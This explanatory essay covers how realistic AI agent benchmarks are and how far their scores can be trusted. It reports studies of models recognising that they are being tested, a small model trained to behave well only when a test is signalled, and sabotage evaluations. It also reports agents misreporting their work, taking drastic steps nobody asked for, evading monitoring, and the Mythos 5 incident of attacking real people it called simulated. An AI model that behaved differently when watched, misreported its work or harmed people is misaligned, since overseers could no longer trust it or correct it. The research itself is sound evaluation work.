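More than three quarters of the findings come from Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems from OpenAI. Its tasks derive from published papers, and agents mostly found the paper and copied its solution. Two models made 960 attempts in total, so the 331 findings are 34% of attempts, assuming no failed runs involved the shortcut. The two models had similar rates, 65.0% and 69.7% of passing runs, which suggests that the problem lies more in the test than in one model's behavior.

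Five of the nine other sets had no findings. The nine include five internal tests at Tencent, where several of the researchers work, and those five had only 3 findings in 981 runs. This may be partly because agents can't look up answers that nobody has published.

The figures also depend on the judge. Shao and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs. It flagged 29 of the 38 runs in which people had identified copying, and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. The 67% could therefore be too low. On 21 runs from another benchmark, its labels all matched the human ones. But these checks cover only two of the 15 benchmarks, and the judge's settings and the amount of human review varied between batches, so small differences between benchmarks mean little.

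The researchers could calculate G in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The highest value came from an empty submission that received full marks. In another case, the builders had listed variables in an order that gave away part of the answer, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The lowest value came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. All five cases had a known shortcut and a usable comparison, so they show how large the inflation can be but not how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

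### Why more realism means more to check

Shao and colleagues argue that each step towards realism creates new places where a test can fail. An agent given a fixed list of questions can score well without doing the task only if it already knows the answers. An agent with access to files may also find test material in them. If the environment keeps its state between runs, the agent may find traces of an earlier attempt, and live feedback lets it adjust its work to the grader. Messick similarly worried that the rich context of lifelike tests for people contains unintended clues.

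The argument is a convincing reason to check every new feature, but the audit didn't test it. The researchers didn't make any benchmark more realistic and count the shortcuts before and after. The rates they found also don't rise consistently with realism. The highest rate came from science problems with published answers, and several sets of software tasks had no findings. The researchers conclude that failures depend on which shortcuts a test makes available, and that the type or difficulty of the task doesn't determine whether they occur.

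Some realistic features also remove shortcuts. Real customers have different orders, and a test that copies this variety keeps an agent from scoring well by replay. The risk of shortcuts comes mainly from features that give the agent more information, such as web access, shared files or an archive of old cases. A builder who adds one of these should repeat the trial runs and look for answers that the agent can now reach.

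Realism can lower scores too. OSWorld includes tasks on live websites, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section. As a result, one agent's measured success rate in that section was 28 percentage points too low.

### Checking the parts of a task against each other

Many of these faults are mismatches between parts of a task that each look reasonable alone. Suh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSuite*, automate the search for them with a method called COBA, short for component-based benchmark auditing. It compares the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. Simple programmed rules catch some mismatches, and a language model helps review the rest. In the refund test, COBA's comparisons might turn up problems like these:

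- A customer asks about a kettle, but the order record lists a toaster.
- The expected answer is a partial refund, but the refund tool can only return the full price.
- The expected refund is $40, but the scoring rule requires $44 because it includes postage.

The contract audits described earlier would miss all three if every tool matched its description. Suh and colleagues report that COBA's findings closely match those of expert reviewers and that flawed tasks can change the results of model evaluations.

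Tu and colleagues used a similar method, having five models each compare the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment of 50 bioinformatics tasks. Experts had already identified 24 problems in the tasks. Together the models found 20 of these, while the best single model found 13. The audit cost less than $15, but people had to sort through its 383 findings, many of which were duplicates or minor warnings. Unlike the experts, all five models noticed that the reference solution for one task dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned.

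An automated audit can also correctly flag a task as faulty but give the wrong reason. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.4 identified the correct cause of 35% to 60% of the defects that benchmark developers had acknowledged. Counting every faulty task it flagged, whatever reason it gave, would have overstated its success rate by up to 54 percentage points. A builder who trusts a wrong diagnosis may change a sound rubric and leave the fault in place.

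Whether a benchmark is worth auditing depends partly on what its scores are used to claim. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re (2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the agents' order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The old scores were good enough for most comparisons between those agents, but they understated how often some agents could complete the tasks.

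## When the agent can tell that it is being tested

Even a test without shortcuts can mislead if the agent treats it differently from real work. This is usually a small problem for tests of skill, because suspecting a test doesn't help an agent find the right order. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable because they measure what an agent chooses to do, and that choice may depend on whether the agent thinks it is being tested.

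Suppose the refund shop wants to know whether the agent ever invents a courier's confirmation to close a difficult case. If the agent suspects that someone is checking its honesty, it may report truthfully during the test and invent confirmations afterwards. The test therefore has to be realistic even in details that a test of skill could ignore. Order numbers that run from 1 to 100 don't make refunds any easier, but the agent may infer from them that the shop isn't real.

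Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, writes an agent's policy as π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the interaction history h and a signal z that carries some information about whether this is a test. Two agents can then behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, so evaluators can't distinguish them by their test results. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example when an agent has a habit that happens to depend on test-like wording.

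To show that such agents can exist, he trained a small Llama model to comply when the prompt clearly signalled a test and to behave differently when it didn't. The example doesn't show how common such agents are. The argument also depends on the agent recognising the test, so it is weaker when tests are harder to recognise. Even then, a test covers only the situations it includes.

### Two beliefs that bias a score in opposite directions

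*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Simulation awareness* is its belief that the people or systems it is dealing with aren't real. A model can have one without the other, just as a learner on a driving test knows they are being tested but also knows the pedestrians are real.

Anthropic points out that a model may act more cautiously in a test than in real use, so evaluation awareness tends to make it look safer than it is. Simulation awareness can make it look worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that a model may be careless because it believes it is in a toy environment.

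Suppose that the refund agent invents confirmations in 5% of real cases, where it always assumes that it is doing ordinary work. In the test, its beliefs vary from run to run:

| What the agent believes | Share of test runs | Runs with an invented confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is checking its honesty | 45% | 0% |
| The customers aren't real | 15% | 20% |
| This is ordinary work | 40% | 5% |

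The overall rate in the test is 0.45 × 0 + 0.15 × 20% + 0.40 × 5% = 5%, which matches the real rate by luck. If the builder makes the customers so convincing that the agent treats those 15% of runs as ordinary work, the measured rate falls to 2.75%, which is less accurate even though the environment is more realistic.

Published figures don't always distinguish between a model's belief that it is being tested and its belief that its environment is simulated. OpenAI found what it calls evaluation awareness in 0.76% of its staff's real coding sessions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, cites a 0.76% rate from OpenAI's internal traffic as simulation awareness. Under either description, models sometimes suspect that real work is a test or a simulation.

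### Two measures of what a model has noticed

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is the number of runs in which a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. This number is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. It also depends on how much of the model's reasoning the testers can read.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studies another measure, the *realism win rate*. A judge model reads two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and decides which is real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it mistakes the test transcript for the real one. A rate of 50% means the judge does no better than guessing, while a rate of 10% means it identifies the real transcript nine times out of ten.

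In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use a copy of the tested model as the judge and argue that this measures something close to an upper bound on evaluation awareness. The judge sees a complete transcript, has a real one to compare it with, and is told what to look for. An agent in the middle of a task has none of these advantages, so it will probably notice less.

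The bounds can be very far apart. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on tests of scheming. The model showed awareness of an alignment test in its reasoning in 26.8% of runs. When the researchers showed the runs to separate copies of the model and asked directly, the copies classified 99.99% of them as tests.

Direct questions also produce false alarms. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. A paired comparison reduces this problem, because a judge that rates every transcript as a likely test will rate both that way. But the result then depends on which real transcripts are used. When the researchers paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake the ones with harmful requests for tests. A test that involves harmful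 requests may therefore have a low win rate against everyday coding sessions even if its tools are perfect.

The win rate also depends on which model is the judge. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the test as the real transcript in 66% of pairs, Sonnet 4.6 in 12% and Opus 4.7 in 3%. An environment that seems real to current models may therefore be recognized as a test by later ones.

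### When the task gives the test away

Much of this research uses Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave. An *auditor* model receives a short description of a scenario, then plays the user, writes the tested model's standing instructions and makes up the results of that model's tool calls. This is quick to set up, but the auditor may invent suspiciously convenient tools or implausible replies.

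In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants at an AI company. They examined the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and gave the auditor's scenarios similar instructions and tools.

They also separated two reasons why a model might recognise a test. The environment may look artificial, or the task may be a kind that mostly occurs in tests. To isolate the effect of the environment, they had the auditor recreate ordinary tasks from the Institute's own use of Claude Code. The models could barely distinguish these recreations from the original sessions. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily, even with the same improved environment.

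Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may do little harm to a test's validity. If a strange request would make a model equally suspicious in real use, the test still represents what the model would do there. This is right as long as such requests occur in real use and look the same there.

The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. With reasoning switched on, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of runs, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The lack of confirmed sabotage is only partly reassuring because, as the researchers note, a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

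Kissane and colleagues found the same limit. They gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to build its environments from. In scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on an impossible programming task, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, it stayed near zero. Rewriting that scenario to be more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to only 19.3%.

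### Making an audit harder to recognise

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed two methods that can work together. *Critique refinement* improves what the auditor says and does:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a message from the user or the result of a tool call.
2. A copy of the tested model reads the conversation and the draft, then suggests how to make the draft look more like real use.
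3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the tested model compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more real. That version goes into the next round.
5. In the main experiment, four drafts each go through two rounds, and the four winners then compete in a knockout. The audit continues with the overall winner.

The other method, *DISH* (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), changes the software around the tested model by running the model inside a real coding agent's harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, rather than an imitation. The researchers intercept the messages between the harness and the model so that the auditor can control the scenario. According to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the model gets the same instructions and tool definitions as in real use, and the auditor interacts with it as a human user would.

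The table gives the realism win rates. The researchers tested critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and DISH on 24 coding scenarios, half of which were rewordings of the other half.

| Tested model | Varied scenarios, standard audit | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios, standard audit | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
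| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped every model, but Opus 4.8 still identified the real transcript in 93% of pairs. Critique refinement also reduced unprompted mentions of a test, though the change is unclear for GPT-5.5, which made few to begin with. DISH didn't reduce these mentions, and its effect on the win rate was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Using both methods gave the highest win rates on the coding scenarios. On recreations of 50 real coding tasks, however, combining the methods brought no consistent gain, and neither method got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to a 20% win rate.

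More rounds of criticism worked much better than more drafts. With 16 rounds, Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. This makes sense because each round can remove a giveaway that the critic pointed out, whereas a new draft may well repeat it.

### The cost of a more realistic audit

An audit can become more realistic because it no longer tests anything. A simulated customer who never asks for a forbidden refund is believable, but the shop learns nothing about how the agent handles such requests. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had judge models rate, from 0 to 1, how well each audit kept to its intended purpose. The rating fell modestly for three of the models, but from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5.

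To find the cause, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The rating recovered only when they replaced the critic. As the critic, GPT-5.5 mentioned the scenario's specific purpose about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so it more often steered the auditor away from that purpose. Realism still improved in the scenarios where the audit kept to its purpose, so drifting off the subject doesn't explain the gains.

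The audits also found different kinds of misconduct. Requests became less openly harmful, built up more gradually and put less pressure on the model. Ratings of concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5:

- Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work. The number of audits with a serious case of this or similar compliance rose from 4 to 19.
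- Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work or skipped an approval step, with serious cases up from 5 to 14. In one audit, it told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file.
- GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, with serious cases down from 13 to 5. In a standard audit set in a power station, it sent an alert to the regulator after a manager had ordered it to stand down. In the more realistic version, the manager gave no such order and GPT-5.5 raised the matter internally.

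The audits changed in too many other ways for the changed ratings to show that evaluation awareness affects audits, though the researchers take them as a sign that it does and may be right. GPT-5.5 may have behaved better simply because nobody provoked it. Kissane and colleagues kept the scenarios much closer to the originals, and Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating didn't change significantly when the environment became more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite tests of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero. So a builder can't assume that a more realistic test will find either more or less misconduct.

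A builder with a fixed budget also has to choose between critique refinement and a longer audit. The researchers let the standard auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches, which cost roughly as much as critique refinement. Its most successful attempts provoked more misconduct than critique refinement did, but they were less realistic. The longer audit is better for finding out whether a model can be provoked into misconduct at all, and critique refinement is better if the model may be behaving well because it recognises the test.

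### Tests built from real usage

Testers can start from real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this *deployment simulation*. They take conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for misconduct. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to see how well the simulation predicted the model's misconduct. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had begun using the method in its safety reviews.

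The resulting tests are much harder to recognise. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons in which a type of misconduct became at least 1.5 times more or less common, while conventional tests made from deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was in predicting how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

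Agents are harder to simulate this way because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. When a model invented the tool results, as in Petri, a judge mistook the simulated session for a real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. The researchers then gave the model the original session, a copy of the code from the date of that session, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to some services. With these, the judge made the mistake in 49.5% of comparisons, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

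OpenAI used this method on 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. A monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs, 53% fewer than the 73 flagged for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When tasks where either model showed this awareness were left out, the reduction was similar, at 57%. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't account for runs where Astra recognised the test without saying so. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent tester, had a similar difficulty and concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

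The refund shop could take chats from last year, cut each one off after a customer's message, restore the order records from that day and let the agent reply. To continue past that reply, the shop would need a simulated customer. The method also tends to miss very rare failures, and old conversations can't show what users will ask of an agent with new abilities.

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, which were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Researchers can also study misconduct directly in real use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of them and severely misrepresented their success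 in about 2%. Evaluation awareness is much less of a concern in real sessions, but any harm has already happened by the time researchers study them.

### Safe answers and unsafe actions

An easier way to test a model's conduct is to describe a situation and ask what it would do. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured how well these answers predict the model's actions. It used eleven laboratory and household tasks in which a seemingly harmless request would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, the user wants a knife moved off a chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box.

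Each task has six versions, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to a simulation in which the model controls a robot arm and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Every version contains the information needed to notice the danger. In early trials, models often suspected a test when the danger appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before it.

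Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three models whose weights are public:

| Model | Chat | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

The three closed models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase. A chat test would have ranked DeepSeek alongside the GPT models, although DeepSeek was far more dangerous when controlling the arm.

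Failing to notice the danger explains only part of this, since across all six versions, models had pointed out the danger before acting in 73% of the unsafe runs. They also gave in to a user's insistence about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. The arm is simulated, so 80% isn't an estimate for real robots. Still, the results are a good reason to test an agent with the tools it will use instead of asking what it would do with them.

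### The Institute's investigation of its July incident

In July 2026, during one of the Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It described them as simulated and part of the exercise. The Institute published its analysis in November as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

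When the transcript of a long agent run becomes too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers edited one of these summaries. It had wrongly described real people as simulated, so they first corrected the wording, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the person under attack was real and had no connection to the evaluation. From each version, they either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the tool results, or asked it directly about the situation. Nothing in these experiments reached the real internet.

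Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even when given all 16 clarifications. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

All of the seven models in the main comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 often continued an attack in situations where, if asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the question was only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

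Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the person was simulated. One was that the person openly used AI coding tools, which many real programmers also do. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this *motivated reasoning* and suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was wrong. They could not check this because they lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training.

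The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this main analysis because its simulation awareness was too high for the results to be trusted. If a model believes that the simulator is making everything up, its decision to continue is weak evidence of how it would treat a person it believed to be real. The exclusion was reasonable, but it meant the analysis had no answer for one of the most capable models.

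The researchers included Astra in a larger evaluation of 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, which measured how often models tried to attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

Awareness of the test could have biased these figures in both directions. Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% may be higher than the rate in a real setting. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect this, so their low rates may understate the rates in a real setting. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising the test.

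### Whether misconduct in a simulation counts

People shoot characters in video games even though they would never shoot a real person. A model that correctly believes its victims are software may likewise be treating the test as a game, and it might behave differently in real use. On this view, a tester should discard runs in which the model writes that the setting is simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence anyway. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said that its victims were simulated, but they were real people. Anthropic has reported similar incidents of its own. The model's reasons were often invalid and always favoured continuing, so its statement that a person is simulated is weak evidence about what it would do to a real person. The sessions in which OpenAI's models doubted that real work was real support the same conclusion.

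The reply has a weakness, because the follow-up experiments were also simulations, and Mythos 5 may have persisted through 16 clarifications partly because it detected that the replay wasn't real. The researchers think this had little effect on their main findings, since Mythos 5 stated that its tool results were fabricated in less than 10% of runs in the larger evaluation. The July attack is also stronger evidence than any of the simulations, because it happened on the real internet.

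I think the reply justifies counting the misconduct but not treating its frequency in the test as a forecast. OpenAI reports that in an earlier round of the Institute's evaluation, where Astra attacked less often, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The rate evidently depends heavily on the details of the setting, but the 60 attacks were still a failure for the developer to investigate.

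If the refund agent invents a courier's confirmation and explains in its reasoning that the customer is only simulated, the shop should count the run as a failure and record the explanation separately. The grader shouldn't accept the explanation as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The shop should also keep the runs in which the agent behaved well after mentioning a test, but report them separately. If these make up a large share of the clean runs, the low rate of misconduct is weak evidence of how the agent will treat real customers.

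## Separating environment error from grading error

If the refund agent does worse in the shop than the builder expected from its test score of 0.65, the environment may have been too easy, the grader too lenient, or both. The builder can't tell which to repair from the score alone, but can find out by changing one part of the test while holding the other fixed.

### Regrading and rerunning

*Regrading* means giving the recorded runs to a better grader, usually an expert with the full record. Because the agent's behaviour is fixed, any change in the score comes from the grading. METR did this by having maintainers review code that had already passed SWE-bench's tests. In another study, four graders judged the same banking files. Regrading can't show how the agents would have done in another setting, such as a real project where they could revise their code after review.

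*Rerunning* means testing the same agent again in a more realistic environment, with the same harness and grader. The τ-bench study that replaced simulated customers with people is an example. But any grading mistakes affect the scores in both environments, so the difference between them can be wrong too.

### All four combinations

Combining the two comparisons gives a two-by-two design. Suppose the agent handles 400 requests in the simulated shop and 400 similar ones in the real shop, where staff can reverse its mistakes. The automatic grader and an expert both grade all 800 runs. (These numbers are invented, and for now the expert is always right.)

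| | Automatic grader | Expert | Grading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Real shop | 0.5375 | 0.45 | +0.0875 |
| Difference between shops | 0.1125 | 0.15 | |

The true environment gap is 0.15, but the gap measured with the automatic grader is only 0.1125. As before, the grader passes 95% of actual successes and 20% of actual failures. The agent has 240 successes in the simulated shop and 180 in the real one, so 60 successes have become failures. The grader would pass 57 of those 60 if they were successes, and it still passes 12 of them when they are failures, so its passes fall by only 45, from 260 to 215.

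In general, if s and f are the same in both settings,

difference in scores = (s − f) × true difference

Here s − f is 0.75, so the measured effect of the environment is a quarter smaller than the true effect. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for comparisons between models and call s − f Youden's J, its name in medical testing.

The grading error is larger in the real shop because the agent fails more often there. A builder who measured the environment's effect with the automatic grader and the grading error in the real shop would get 0.1125 and 0.0875, and might think the two problems were about equally serious. In the simulated test that produced the 0.65, the environment gap is three times the grading gap, so the environment needs repair first.

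Regrading also gives more precise results than rerunning, because both graders judge the same runs. With 400 runs per setting, the 95% margin of error is about 0.03 for the grading gap in the simulated shop and about 0.07 for the environment gap. With 100 runs per setting, the margin for the environment gap would be almost 0.14, nearly as large as the gap itself.

Real experts make mistakes too. If the expert's own s − f were 0.9, the expert would report an environment effect of 0.135 instead of 0.15.

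The design shows that the environment is at fault, but not which part. To find out, the builder can add one feature at a time, such as the tool's timeouts, to the simulated shop and have the expert grade the new runs. If forgetful customers and timeouts make each other worse, their separate effects won't add up to the whole gap.

### When the grader's error rates change

With a constant s and f, the builder could skip the expert's grading in the real shop and divide 0.1125 by 0.75 to get 0.15. But real chats are messier, and the grader may find failures harder to recognise there. If f rose to 0.40 in the real shop, the automatic score would be

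0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.6475

The grader would give almost the same score in both shops, and the builder would conclude that the simulation was nearly perfect. Only expert grading in both shops protects against this mistake, because it lets the builder calculate s and f separately for each.

When the builder compares two agents in the same environment, grading errors don't change the ranking if s and f are the same for both agents, but they shrink the difference between the scores, which makes it harder to detect. At s − f = 0.75, the builder needs about 1.8 times as many runs to distinguish the agents as with a perfect grader.

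A less accurate grader may be better for comparing agents. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, about 8% of responses break a safety rule. One grader catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable responses. Another catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The first has lower overall accuracy (85% against 90%), but a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 6.1 points with the first grader and 4.9 with the second.

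If s and f differ between agents, the ranking can be wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Their values of s − f were 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of s and f increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind.

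These were answers to single questions, but agents can differ in the same way. An agent that announces refunds it never made will probably fool a grader more often than one that admits failure. METR found that GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models in its study. Automated tests don't check quality, so they can favour GPT-5 if the score is meant to show whether code is ready to merge.

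Fiedler recommends reporting each model's s − f and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A small difference is only partly reassuring. On mathematics questions, the two models had almost equal true accuracy and showed no clear difference in s − f, yet the judges still put Gemma about 4 points behind.

### A published two-by-two

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, used a two-by-two design to examine their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. They varied the harness instead of comparing a simulation with reality. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records itself, which left the model little to do. The original grader checked the format and the agent's own report of its work, and gave invented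 records the same score as correct ones, 0.987.

The researchers built a reduced harness that leaves these decisions to the model, and a new grader that compares the submitted records with the correct ones. They tested seven models on one task, running each model five times in each harness. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Original grader, original harness | Original grader, reduced harness | New grader, original harness | New grader, reduced harness |
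|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

With the original harness, every model submitted identical records, so changing the grader moved every score by 0.013. Someone who only regraded those runs would have concluded the grading was sound. With the reduced harness, the same grader scored GPT-5 0.23 too low and Llama 0.52 too high. Changing only the harness would have revealed differences between the models but measured them inaccurately.

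The experiment is small, and a low score with the reduced harness doesn't always mean the model handled the faults badly. In a larger set of runs, Llama fetched most of the records but submitted nothing. Still, the results are a good reason to remeasure grading error after any large change to a test.

### Effects of the harness

If the test and the real shop use different harnesses, the effect of that difference becomes part of the environment gap, and the builder may wrongly attribute it to unrealistic customers or tools. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A harness designed for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents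 can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench.

The researchers also had a language model search the records for obstacles such as crashed browsers and missing files. On three benchmarks, agents had met at least one obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The agents might have failed some of those tasks anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much removing the obstacles would raise the scores.

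Zhang and colleagues tried the four harnesses that come with τ-bench and found that switching harnesses could change the same model's score by up to 0.267. But they used only 15 tasks per combination and ran each task once, so chance could explain much of the change.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven benchmarks with one shared harness and compared the results with the published scores. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the published scores were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With the shared harness, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher, at 55.7% compared with 28.7% for GPT-4o. This comparison can't isolate the harness's effect, because other details, such as the simulated customer, may also have changed since the original tests.

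Their comparison of live and saved web pages is better controlled because the harness and grading rules stayed the same. On one set of web-search tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose from 24.5% with live pages to 59.0% with saved ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 71.0% to 78.5%. The researchers had built the saved collection from the benchmark's reference sources and checked it by hand, so it was cleaner than the live web as well as more stable. They therefore warn against attributing the rise to page stability alone.

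### Effects of computing resources

The computer that runs the test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

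As the limits loosened to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages. Under tight limits, this used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

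Adding resources therefore first made the test more reliable and then made it easier. The right limit depends on the computers the agent will use in practice, so the study can't determine it. A company that gives its agents little memory should test them under the same limit. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards with scepticism unless the resource settings are known to match. It also recommends setting each task's memory limit above the amount reserved for it, so that a brief spike in memory use doesn't end the run.

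### Splitting up the variation in scores

A two-by-two comparison becomes awkward when the builder has several simulators, graders and harnesses to compare. *Generalizability theory*, developed for educational and psychological tests, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each of these factors and from their combinations. It then predicts how much more reliable the results would be with more tasks, graders or runs.

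For the refund test, the main sources of variation would be:

- *Agents.* Some agents are better than others across all conditions. This is the difference the test is meant to measure.
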